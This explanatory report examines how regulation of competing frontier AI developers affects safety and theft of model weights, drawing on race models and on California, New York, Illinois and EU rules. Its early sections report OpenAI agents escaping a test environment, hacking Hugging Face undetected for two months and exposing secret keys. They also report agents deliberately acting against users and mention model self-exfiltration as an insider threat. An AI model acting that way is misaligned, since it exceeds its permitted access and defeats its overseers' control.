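# How regulation of competing frontier AI developers affects safety and information security

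## What does it mean for regulation of competing AI developers to succeed?

Governments have begun to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Supporters expect common rules to prevent large-scale harm and theft of the models. Sceptics expect the rules to take up the time of people who already do safety work while preventing little. The two groups disagree about the evidence and about what it means for a rule to work.

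### Who competes, and for what

Three American companies lead the field. In October, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described the frontier as a race between Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) counts only Anthropic and Google, because Pejic doubts that OpenAI can keep raising the money it needs. His doubt is more about OpenAI's finances than the quality of its models, so three is the safer count. The companies behind them are Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, graded all nine on safety, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+ (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).

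The companies compete mainly for capital, because a frontier model requires enormous spending on computing. Anthropic raised $107 billion around its stock market debut in the autumn of 2026. They also compete for customers. By Pejic's figures, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter against OpenAI's $10 billion, and it receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models. ChatGPT still dominates among consumers, but its lead is shrinking. Governments compete too. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that President Trump, speaking largely of China, told the heads of the leading companies in September that there would be a winner, a loser and probably no second place. Competition becomes a race, as this report uses the word, when being first is worth so much that each developer is tempted to trade safety for speed.

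### Two feared outcomes and how they connect

One feared outcome is a model that causes large-scale harm. A person might misuse it to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or the model might act outside its developer's control. A mild version of the second case has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. The agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had moved through several systems unnoticed over two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Two months before that disclosure, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's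 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a more capable group of agents with the same inclinations could have done catastrophic damage. That is a forecast by the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival company. The incident itself shows the narrower point that a leading developer can lose track of its own systems for weeks.

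The other feared outcome is theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold its abilities. According to RAND (2024), a US research organisation, weights are an attractive target because a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Research secrets are also worth stealing. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that stolen methods could save an adversary years of work.

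Theft and harm are linked because a stolen model is less safe than the original. Some of the developer's safeguards are outside the model, such as running it on the developer's own servers, watching for abuse and cutting off abusers. A thief runs the copy elsewhere, without restrictions or monitoring, and none of the safety rules that bind the original developer constrain how the copy is used.

Theft of model weights also takes away time that a leading developer could spend on safety. Suppose a developer is twelve months ahead of its nearest rival. It can spend six months on safety work and still lead. If the rival steals its weights at the start, the lead is gone, and those six months could put the developer behind. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging the Western developers, applies this reasoning to countries: the more likely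 China is to steal American weights, the less an American lead is worth, and the stronger the pressure to race. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a proposal by Amodei that follows the same logic, combining slower development with stronger protection against model theft so that a pause does not hand the lead to China.

The model itself could also carry out the theft. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers, which lists a model that copies itself out of the company among the insider threats. The OpenAI agents obtained secret keys and exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet, though they did not copy themselves out.

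The two goals can also conflict. Outside testers do better work when they have deep access to a model, but each person with that access is another person a spy could bribe or deceive. The European code therefore recommends extensive access only where it is compatible with security. When developers publish their weights, as Mistral and the three Chinese companies do, theft is no longer a concern because anyone can download the model, but the model could still cause harm.

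### Kinds of rule

Six kinds of rule recur in the debate, and most actual laws combine several.

A disclosure rule requires a developer to tell the government or the public something, such as its test results or a serious incident. A required safety framework goes further by making the developer write down how it measures severe risks and what it will do about them, and then follow what it has written. The developer still chooses most of the content. California's SB 53 combines disclosure rules with a required framework and backs both with fines. A performance standard removes that choice by setting a result that every developer must reach, such as securing its model weights against a named class of attacker.

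In a third-party audit, an organisation other than the developer or the government checks whether the developer is keeping its promises or complying with the law. What the auditor can find depends largely on how much access it gets. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack, but they had only a few days and could examine only the week of the attack.

Under licensing, a company may not release a model, or begin certain activities, until an authority has approved it. Advocates of licensing most often cite aviation as the example. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a milder approach, in which developers must submit their models to testing and the government can block or reverse a release that presents unacceptable risks. Under liability, no authority approves releases or activities in advance, but a developer whose model causes harm must pay for it,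 and the prospect of paying is supposed to make the company careful. This incentive is weaker for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

### Four links between a rule and lower risk

Whatever its kind, a rule lowers risk only through a chain of four links.

1. Coverage: the rule reaches the developers, models and activities that create the danger.
2. Behaviour: those developers do something that they would not otherwise have done.
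3. Risk: the change makes harm or theft less likely, or less severe.
4. Net gain: the reduction is worth more than the safety effort that the rule uses up.

A hypothetical rule might require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (a measure of computing work) to have an outside laboratory test whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and to release it only if it passes. The rule's coverage fails if a company builds an equally capable model with slightly less computing, or if the danger arises before release, as it did at OpenAI, whose agents were internal ones under test. The rule adds paperwork without changing behaviour if every covered company already buys such a test. It doesn't reduce the risk if the test is too easy, or if a thief steals the weights of a model that passed and removes the safeguards the laboratory examined. Even a test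 that works may bring no net gain if preparing for it takes three months from engineers who would otherwise have found the hole in the company's network.

The links multiply, so three fairly strong links give only a modest reduction in risk, and one weak link makes the reduction small even if the other two are strong. In a made-up example, a rule covers developers who account for 80% of the total risk, half of that risk lies with developers who change their behaviour, and the change removes 40% of the risk at those developers. The gross reduction is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%. If compliance also displaces other safety work that would have lowered the total risk by 5%, the net reduction is 11%. If the share that changes its behaviour falls from a half to a tenth, the gross reduction drops to about 3%. The displaced work still adds back 5%, because developers that change nothing else must also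 do the paperwork, so the rule raises the total risk slightly.

Disclosure rules affect safety less directly. Publishing a test result makes a model safer only if somebody reacts to it, whether a customer, an investor, or a legislator who now knows what to regulate. Amodei says Anthropic backed transparency laws in 2025 to help legislators learn what to regulate, at a time when nobody knew precisely what form the risks would take. A disclosure rule is therefore hard to judge early, because it can seem useless for years and still improve safety later.

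The fourth link also helps define "waste". Safety effort is the staff, computing power, money and management attention that a developer devotes to safety and security. A rule wastes it when compliance takes up effort that would have lowered risk more if used elsewhere. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic feared early laws would create "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and miss the main dangers. A rule can be expensive without wasting safety effort. If a company hires new people to comply and pays them out of its marketing budget, its safety effort has grown. A rule may also delay useful products, which is a real loss to the public but should be counted separately from wasted safety effort.

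### Lower risk on average, or reliable prevention

A rule can pass all four links and still leave a good chance of disaster. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of three developers has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. A rule that halves the yearly risk at all three lowers this to 26%. That would be a major success by the ordinary standards of public policy, but a rule that leaves a one-in-four chance of catastrophe can't be said to prevent it. To bring the ten-year chance below 1%, each developer's yearly risk would have to fall to about one in 3,000, roughly a sixtieth of its starting level.

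Competition makes this harder in a particular way. If two of the three developers became perfectly safe and the third did not change, the ten-year risk would still be 18%. An average improves whenever anyone improves, whereas reliable prevention depends on the most careless company in the group. The same holds for theft whenever several companies have models of similar ability, since a thief needs only one of them. (Real failures would not be independent, because developers share methods and may share the same blind spot, so these figures show only the shape of the problem.)

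No rule brings the risk to zero. Amodei (2026) accepts this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but holds that the right choices can make the risk very small. "Reliably prevents" therefore has to mean something like keeping the risk very low at every developer able to cause the harm, for as long as the danger lasts. "Reduces risk on average" is a far weaker claim. Evidence of better test practices at most companies, for example, would establish the weaker claim but not the stronger one.

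### Compared with what?

Any verdict on a rule also depends on the alternative, and three alternatives matter.

Without rules, developers would still have some reasons to be careful, and one is recruitment. Amodei writes that Anthropic asks people who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that after a few such messages those companies take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, but concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of industry self-regulation, expects the worst possible outcomes from unconstrained companies chasing market share and investors' money. A law can add less to the extent that Amodei is right.

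Voluntary commitments are a tougher comparison, because they can contain the same promises as a law. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it contains no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors. If the companies keep their word, a law with the same four requirements would change little, but their record gives reason to doubt that they will. 민 (2026), in the Seoul newspaper report *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은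 후퇴*, writes that the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Meta had recently weakened or dropped the internal red lines at which they had said they would halt development. Much of what a law can add is to prevent companies from quietly withdrawing their promises.

The last alternative is to merge the Western developers into one project. This would end domestic racing and leave fewer separate systems to defend. It would also concentrate a great deal of power, and it might provoke China to speed up and try harder to steal the weights. Forethought calls the overall effect very unclear and leans against a merger, mainly because of the concentration of power. It also argues that regulation could reduce racing between separate companies, so a merged project should be compared with well-regulated rivals, since comparing it only with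 unregulated ones makes it look better than it should.

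## Why might competition reduce safety, and can common rules correct it?

The argument that regulation can ease the pressure of a race comes mostly from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Since 2013, economists and AI researchers have built several models of technology races. Most assume that putting more effort into speed leaves less for safety. Their results differ on how dangerous this makes a race, and on whether a common rule would help, do nothing or make things worse.

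### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a ceiling, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions), and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level; otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, for example, the chance of disaster is 30%.

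A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 1 − e if a rival does, where e measures enmity. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Teams therefore don't care who wins when e = 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own safety level. When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning, by more when μ is small. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), where e measures hostility between teams and equals 1 when they are fully hostile. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the risk is 80%. If μ is 2, so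 that skill matters twice as much compared with corner-cutting, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

The race is safer when there are fewer teams, less enmity between them, and a technology that rewards skill over recklessness. The one exception is that extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut corners and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

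### What rivals know about each other

In this model, risk rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. For two hostile teams with μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of zero when neither team knows any team's capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both capabilities are public. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

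The finding that public knowledge of rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous would count against disclosure rules, but it assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption. In its model of two states, a lead only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. Rivals who learn that they are far apart may feel less pressure to cut corners, while rivals who learn that they are close may cut more. In the example plotted in the paper, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above 6. At that level, a lead equal to a tenth of what a state could gain by dropping all precautions gives it about a 65% chance of winning. At lower levels, where luck matters more, public knowledge makes the race safer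 than secrecy does.

The historical cases show both effects. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. In the missile race of the same years, the actual missile counts were secret. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built fast. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. These cases were chosen to fit a model of states, so they are weak evidence about companies.

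For AI, the kind of information a rule discloses probably matters more than the amount. News that a rival is two weeks behind could speed up a close race, but developers have one less reason to cut corners if they know that the rival is keeping its safety promises.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are risky too, both sides take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. The escape of OpenAI's agents during testing suggests that this version is more realistic, since a developer can do damage without winning the race.

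### A common cap as a joint commitment

None of this includes a regulator, but a simpler, hypothetical race shows what one could achieve. Each firm puts a share s of its effort into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its s divided by the sum of every firm's s, and its model is safe with probability 1 − s. The winner gets a prize worth 1, or nothing if there is a disaster. Losers get nothing in either case.

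Suppose each of n equal firms puts a share s of its effort into speed, and its model is safe with probability 1 − s. If one firm raises its s by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about (n − 1)/n percent, and the chance that its model is safe falls by about s/(1 − s) percent. In equilibrium these two changes are equal, so s = (n − 1)/(2n − 1). With two firms, each puts a third of its effort into speed, so the risk of disaster is 33% and each firm can expect 0.33 of the prize. With five firms, the risk is 44%.

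Suppose a regulator now caps s at 0.1 for both firms. The risk drops to 10%. Each firm still wins half the time, but winning is worth more, so the restriction raises each firm's expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.45.

Neither firm could reach this outcome alone. If only one holds to 0.1, the other's best choice is about 0.23. The risk is then about 19%, and the firm that holds to 0.1 gets 0.27, less than it had in the unrestricted race. A firm in this position would sensibly refuse to slow down by itself while asking the government to slow everyone down. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the school's dean, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, says that real developers' calls for regulation need not be public-spirited, because common limits relieve the pressure to match their rivals. On this view, regulation is a joint commitment that firms accept because it also binds their competitors.

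How much the commitment reduces risk depends on which firms it covers and how well it is enforced. If one of five firms is outside the cap, that firm chooses about 0.35 and the risk is 22%, compared with 10% when the cap binds all five. The same would apply to companies that build on a developer's model, if they could add danger of their own. A covered firm also has a reason to cheat, because secretly moving from 0.1 to 0.23 raises its payoff from 0.45 to 0.537 of the prize. To deter this, the expected penalty must exceed the gain of about 0.087. The penalty itself must then be more than about 17% of the prize if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and about 87% if they catch one in ten. For a prize worth $1 trillion, fines would have to exceed about $170 billion in the first case and $870 billion in the second.

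How quickly each firm learns that its rival has stopped also matters. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology, at a growing risk of disaster, until they decide to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop within a bounded distance, even without a regulator. If each learns only after a delay, each would prefer to stop second, and when the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Distrust has a similar effect. When each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

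At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. A regulator that could show each company what the others were doing would provide part of the missing assurance, even if penalties were modest. But when firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can undo an agreement to stop together, because it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

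### The number of firms and the resources they have

A regulator might limit the number of competitors or their computing power instead of capping speed directly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies both limits. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work.

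When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger part of the total on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical number of firms, a firm's expected value from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms race anyway. In the Harris School of Public Policy article, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. If she is right, a company's willingness to race is not evidence that it thinks the race is worthwhile.

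The effect of limiting resources also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Above the critical number, it also makes a disaster more likely once AGI arrives, so a limit on computing power both delays AGI and reduces that risk. Below the critical number, firms with more resources can put more into both safety and speed, so a limit delays AGI but makes it more dangerous when it arrives.

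A government that wants to ration chips would struggle to locate the cutoff between few and many competitors, because it depends on how large the prize and the disaster are, which no regulator can observe. It is unclear whether three leading developers, or nine, count as few. Dziuda suggests combining a reduction in the number of competitors with more support for those that remain. Full merger is a different proposal with its own problems. The model also supports a public project that puts safety ahead of speed, because private competitors would respond by being more careful.

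### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines the danger that comes from when firms release an AI product, rather than how they build it. It considers two firms, each with a product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release now, or test privately for a period and release later if the test finds no problem. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market after its rival enters. If a released product is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe, and the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product.

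An invented example illustrates the problem. Suppose two firms' products have a 20% chance of being unsafe, any flaw is shared by both, and private tests always catch it. With the whole market, a firm earns 1 per period from a safe product and loses 4.5 in a catastrophe. A firm that releases early and holds the whole market therefore loses 0.1 on average in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5). Over two periods, each firm expects 0.40 if both wait and 0.35 if both rush, so each would prefer that both wait.

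Whether firms rush or wait depends on how much of the market an early mover keeps. At 70%, a firm that rushes while its rival waits gets a payoff of 0.46, and the rival gets 0.24. Rushing is better whatever the other firm does, so both rush. At 60%, each firm does best by copying the other, so they might both wait, or both rush because each fears being left behind. At 55%, both wait.

Liability can stop a single firm from releasing too early, but it isn't always enough when firms compete. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist releases at the right time for society if its liability equals the total harm divided by one plus the benefit to consumers, with harm and benefit both measured relative to the firm's profit. For a harm of 9 and a consumer benefit of 1, that liability is 4.5, the figure used above. Two competitors facing the same liability still rush when the early mover keeps 70%.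 Competing firms therefore also need a measure that weakens the early mover's advantage or, where that isn't possible, a regulator that can hold back a release based on a risk assessment.

The model can also go wrong in the other direction. If private tests are poor and the two products share their flaws, the best test of a firm's product is its rival's release. Each firm then prefers to let the other go first, and releases can come later than the firms would choose if they acted together. A mandatory delay would do little for safety there. (When the harm to society is large, waiting may still be better for the public.)

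Assuming that withdrawing a product ends the harm makes early release look less dangerous than it could be. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty chatbot on the developer's own servers, but wrong for stolen weights or a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

### Races that do not need a rule

A rule is useful only where firms take less care than they would like everyone to take. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) looked for such cases in *To regulate or not* by simulating developers who copy whichever strategy earns the most. In the simulation, careful developers pay for precautions and work at normal speed, while careless ones work faster but risk losing everything.

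Suppose developers are in a short race for a final prize far larger than any income along the way, and careless developers work 1.5 times as fast. If everyone is careless, the prize comes 1.5 times as quickly, but there is a risk of losing everything. Developers get a better return if everyone is careful once that risk is above 33% (in general, 1 − 1/speed). But a single careless developer beats a careful one to the whole prize, so carelessness spreads unless the risk is above 78% (1 − 1/(3 × speed)). Between 33% and 78%, competition makes developers careless even though they would all do better if everyone were careful, so a rule that enforces care benefits them. Above 78%, the rule changes nothing because they are already careful. Below 33%, it delays a benefit that was worth the risk.

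In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, careful strategies usually win without intervention. Developers can even be too cautious, and Han and colleagues find cases where policy should encourage risk-taking. Monitoring also works better in a long race. A developer that is caught loses one round's income, which is a larger penalty when income is the main reward than when a huge prize is close.

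The general lesson is sound, and it matches the requirement that a rule must change behaviour to reduce risk. The percentages should not guide policy, because they count only the developers' own payoffs. Even in the version where a disaster spreads, it harms only those in the race, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. Counting everyone else's losses would shrink the range in which a safety rule does harm, perhaps to very little if the disaster is large enough. More competitors also enlarge the trap. With many teams in a short race, the zone in which developers are careful without a rule disappears.

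### How much depends on the assumptions

The results of these models depend heavily on three assumptions: that one developer wins everything, that a given gain in speed always reduces safety by the same amount, and that no developer benefits from being trusted. The made-up race is simple enough to recalculate without them. The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Version of the made-up race | Risk with two firms | Risk with five firms |
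|---|---|---|
| Basic race | 33% | 44% |
| Each loser gets half the prize if the winner's model is safe | 20% | 29% |
| Customers avoid careless firms | 25% | 31% |
| A new technique halves the danger at any speed | 33% | 44% |
| Common cap of 0.1 on speed | 10% | 10% |
| New technique and common cap together | 5% | 5% |

Today's market has no single winner, and coming second has been worth many billions of dollars. It is unclear whether AGI would change this, and RAND describes two views. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until an early lead wears away. In the second, AGI differs from past technologies in ways that could let the leader stay ahead. Developers who believe the second view will behave as if there were one prize, even if they are wrong. When losers get half the prize, the risk with two firms falls from 33% to 20%, which is still twice the risk under the cap.

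In the row for the new technique, the danger at any given speed halves, but the two firms double their speed effort from a third to two thirds, so the risk ends up where it began. Under a cap they can't do this, and the whole benefit goes to safety. The two effects cancel exactly because the simple formula treats danger as proportional to speed effort, and real developers could not double their pace at will. Some safety work even helps a developer compete, since customers want models that follow instructions. Still, developers may use part of any safety improvement to go faster.

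The table accounts for trust by making a firm's appeal to customers proportional to s × (1 − s), so that customers care about safety as well as speed. With two firms, this lowers the risk by about a quarter. Supporters of competition rely mainly on customers rewarding safety, and how strongly real customers do so is an empirical question.

### Competing on safety

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, argued in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them. In his view, a safety-minded company at the frontier can develop precautions cheap enough that its rivals adopt them. It can also try out policies that regulators later make compulsory, and publish what it learns about powerful models. Like Amodei, he expects recruitment to put pressure on competitors.

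Karnofsky draws a comparison with farm animal campaigns. Campaigners who asked companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs made much faster progress than those who sought new laws, because the change cost companies little compared with bad publicity. He puts compliance with the pledges at about 50%, maybe more. That is a great success for hens, but it would be a poor result for a danger in which the most careless company may decide the outcome. Karnofsky describes the aim as making the situation better, not making it good.

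Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors give this view some theoretical support. In their model, a firm can gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer path, because its rivals slow down in response. The made-up race shows the same effect on a small scale. If one of two firms can bind itself publicly before the other chooses, its best promise is to put 0.28 of its effort into speed instead of 0.33. The other firm then drops to 0.32, both earn slightly more than before, and the risk falls from 33% to 30%. A common cap lowers the risk to 10%. Self-interest therefore supports a little voluntary restraint, but only if rivals believe the promise.

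Such promises are hard to believe now that several leading developers have weakened or dropped their own red lines. Forethought lists as an open question whether races to the top outweigh races to the bottom. Competition on safety probably works well for precautions that require little sacrifice and worst for those that would make a developer lose its lead, so a law would help most with the latter.

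### Developers who do not want to slow down

Karnofsky also has a deeper objection to the race models. He told Wiblin that most people who worry about AI picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The made-up race has this form, since each side gains by cheating on the cap even when the other obeys. Karnofsky thinks the dilemma explains almost nothing about AI, because too many of the people involved do not believe in the danger or do not mind it, and have no wish to slow down. If Anthropic withdrew, he says, its competitors would celebrate and hire its staff. Even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, he expects progress would slow only slightly.

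Karnofsky has an interest in this conclusion, because his wife is a cofounder and the president of Anthropic and the argument justifies what the company does. But the argument doesn't depend on his motives. If one of the two firms in the made-up race sees no danger, it puts everything into speed. The worried firm responds by putting 0.41 into speed, and the risk of disaster is 83%. If the worried firm quits, the risk is 100%. In this extreme example, leaving the race makes things worse, as Karnofsky argues.

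Others reject the prisoner's dilemma for the opposite reason. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that if disaster is likely enough, neither side would want to build a dangerous system while the other held back. A 10% chance is enough if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. The race is then a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. The hard part is reassuring each other, and enforcement matters much less. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result for two countries. When the perceived dangers outweigh the advantage of being first, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

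The people in charge hold different beliefs about AI, and those beliefs determine which description fits. The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei fit a stag hunt. Grace (2026) points out in *An easy coordination problem?* that four of the people who seem to be giving in to the race also call AI a huge and imminent risk to humanity. That is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's claim that the coordination problem explains almost nothing. Still, a few well-funded people who doubt the risk could keep a race going, which is enough to support his objection.

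Despite his objection, Karnofsky told Wiblin that he sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy, and that high assurance would require everyone to comply with the same rules. Firms that fear a disaster gain from a common cap and may ask for one. A firm that sees no danger expects 0.71 of the prize without the cap and 0.50 with it, so it will lobby against the rule and then be tempted to break it. It expects to gain 0.41 of the prize by cheating while its rival obeys, nearly five times what a firm that takes the danger seriously would expect to gain. A penalty just large enough to deter the worried firm would therefore be far too small to deter this one.

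## What rules do frontier developers face at the end of 2026?

A common cap on speed gave the best results in the race models, but none of the main rules in the United States or the European Union sets one. Developers instead face overlapping duties to publish what they do, report incidents and keep their own promises. Two regimes, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, were in force on 5 December 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has no comparable law and relies on an executive order and an accord, both voluntary for companies.

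### Three similar state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, sets two tiers of duties. The lower tier applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a short report with each new model, covering basics such as intended uses, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. A company that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

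A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten subjects. They include how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages risks from models its own staff use. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

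These duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

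California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for violations of the developer's own framework. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so they face no fine for failing to report incidents as required.

SB 53 does not require a model to pass any test. A developer that finds a severe risk and publishes an honest summary of it may still release the model, unless its own framework forbids the release. The developer may also weaken that framework, even by removing a red line, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law sets no standard for a good justification.

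New York first passed a different law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed a replacement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers had replaced much of the original text with California's.

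Where New York's version still differs from California's, it is mostly stricter. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the period starts once it has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay the office's running costs.

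That department can write further rules to implement the act, a broad power that California did not give its own agency. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects it may seek a similar leading role in AI. It could, for example, specify what a detailed account of weight security must contain. Whether it could also require a certain level of security is untested.

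Illinois became the last state in the group when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Registration requirements and whistleblower protections take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft gives the same date for incident reporting. The requirements for a safety framework and annual audits take effect on 1 January 2028.

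The delay makes less difference because large developers already need a framework for California. The audits are the main new requirement. An auditor will have to assess a company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the act (National Law Review, 2026), which is narrower than assessing whether its models are safe.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act binds every company that has trained a model with at least 10^25 operations and deployed it in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. The Code of Practice, which Kodama and Chen summarise, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the act, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

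Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the duty behind it whether or not they sign. The EU has expected signatories to follow the code since August 2025, and the European Commission has had power to enforce the rules since August 2026.

Signatories must assess and manage four kinds of risk. Three roughly match those on the American list, but the fourth, harmful manipulation, isn't on it. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators for each new model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer". The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. It requires companies to keep their risk staff independent and properly resourced. Many of these provisions use words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", so the practical burden will depend on how strictly the AI Office interprets them.

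The act may not cover models still under development, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the definition arguably leaves out that case. The state laws, by contrast, explicitly mention internal use.

### What Washington has arranged

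President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, who are meant to use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

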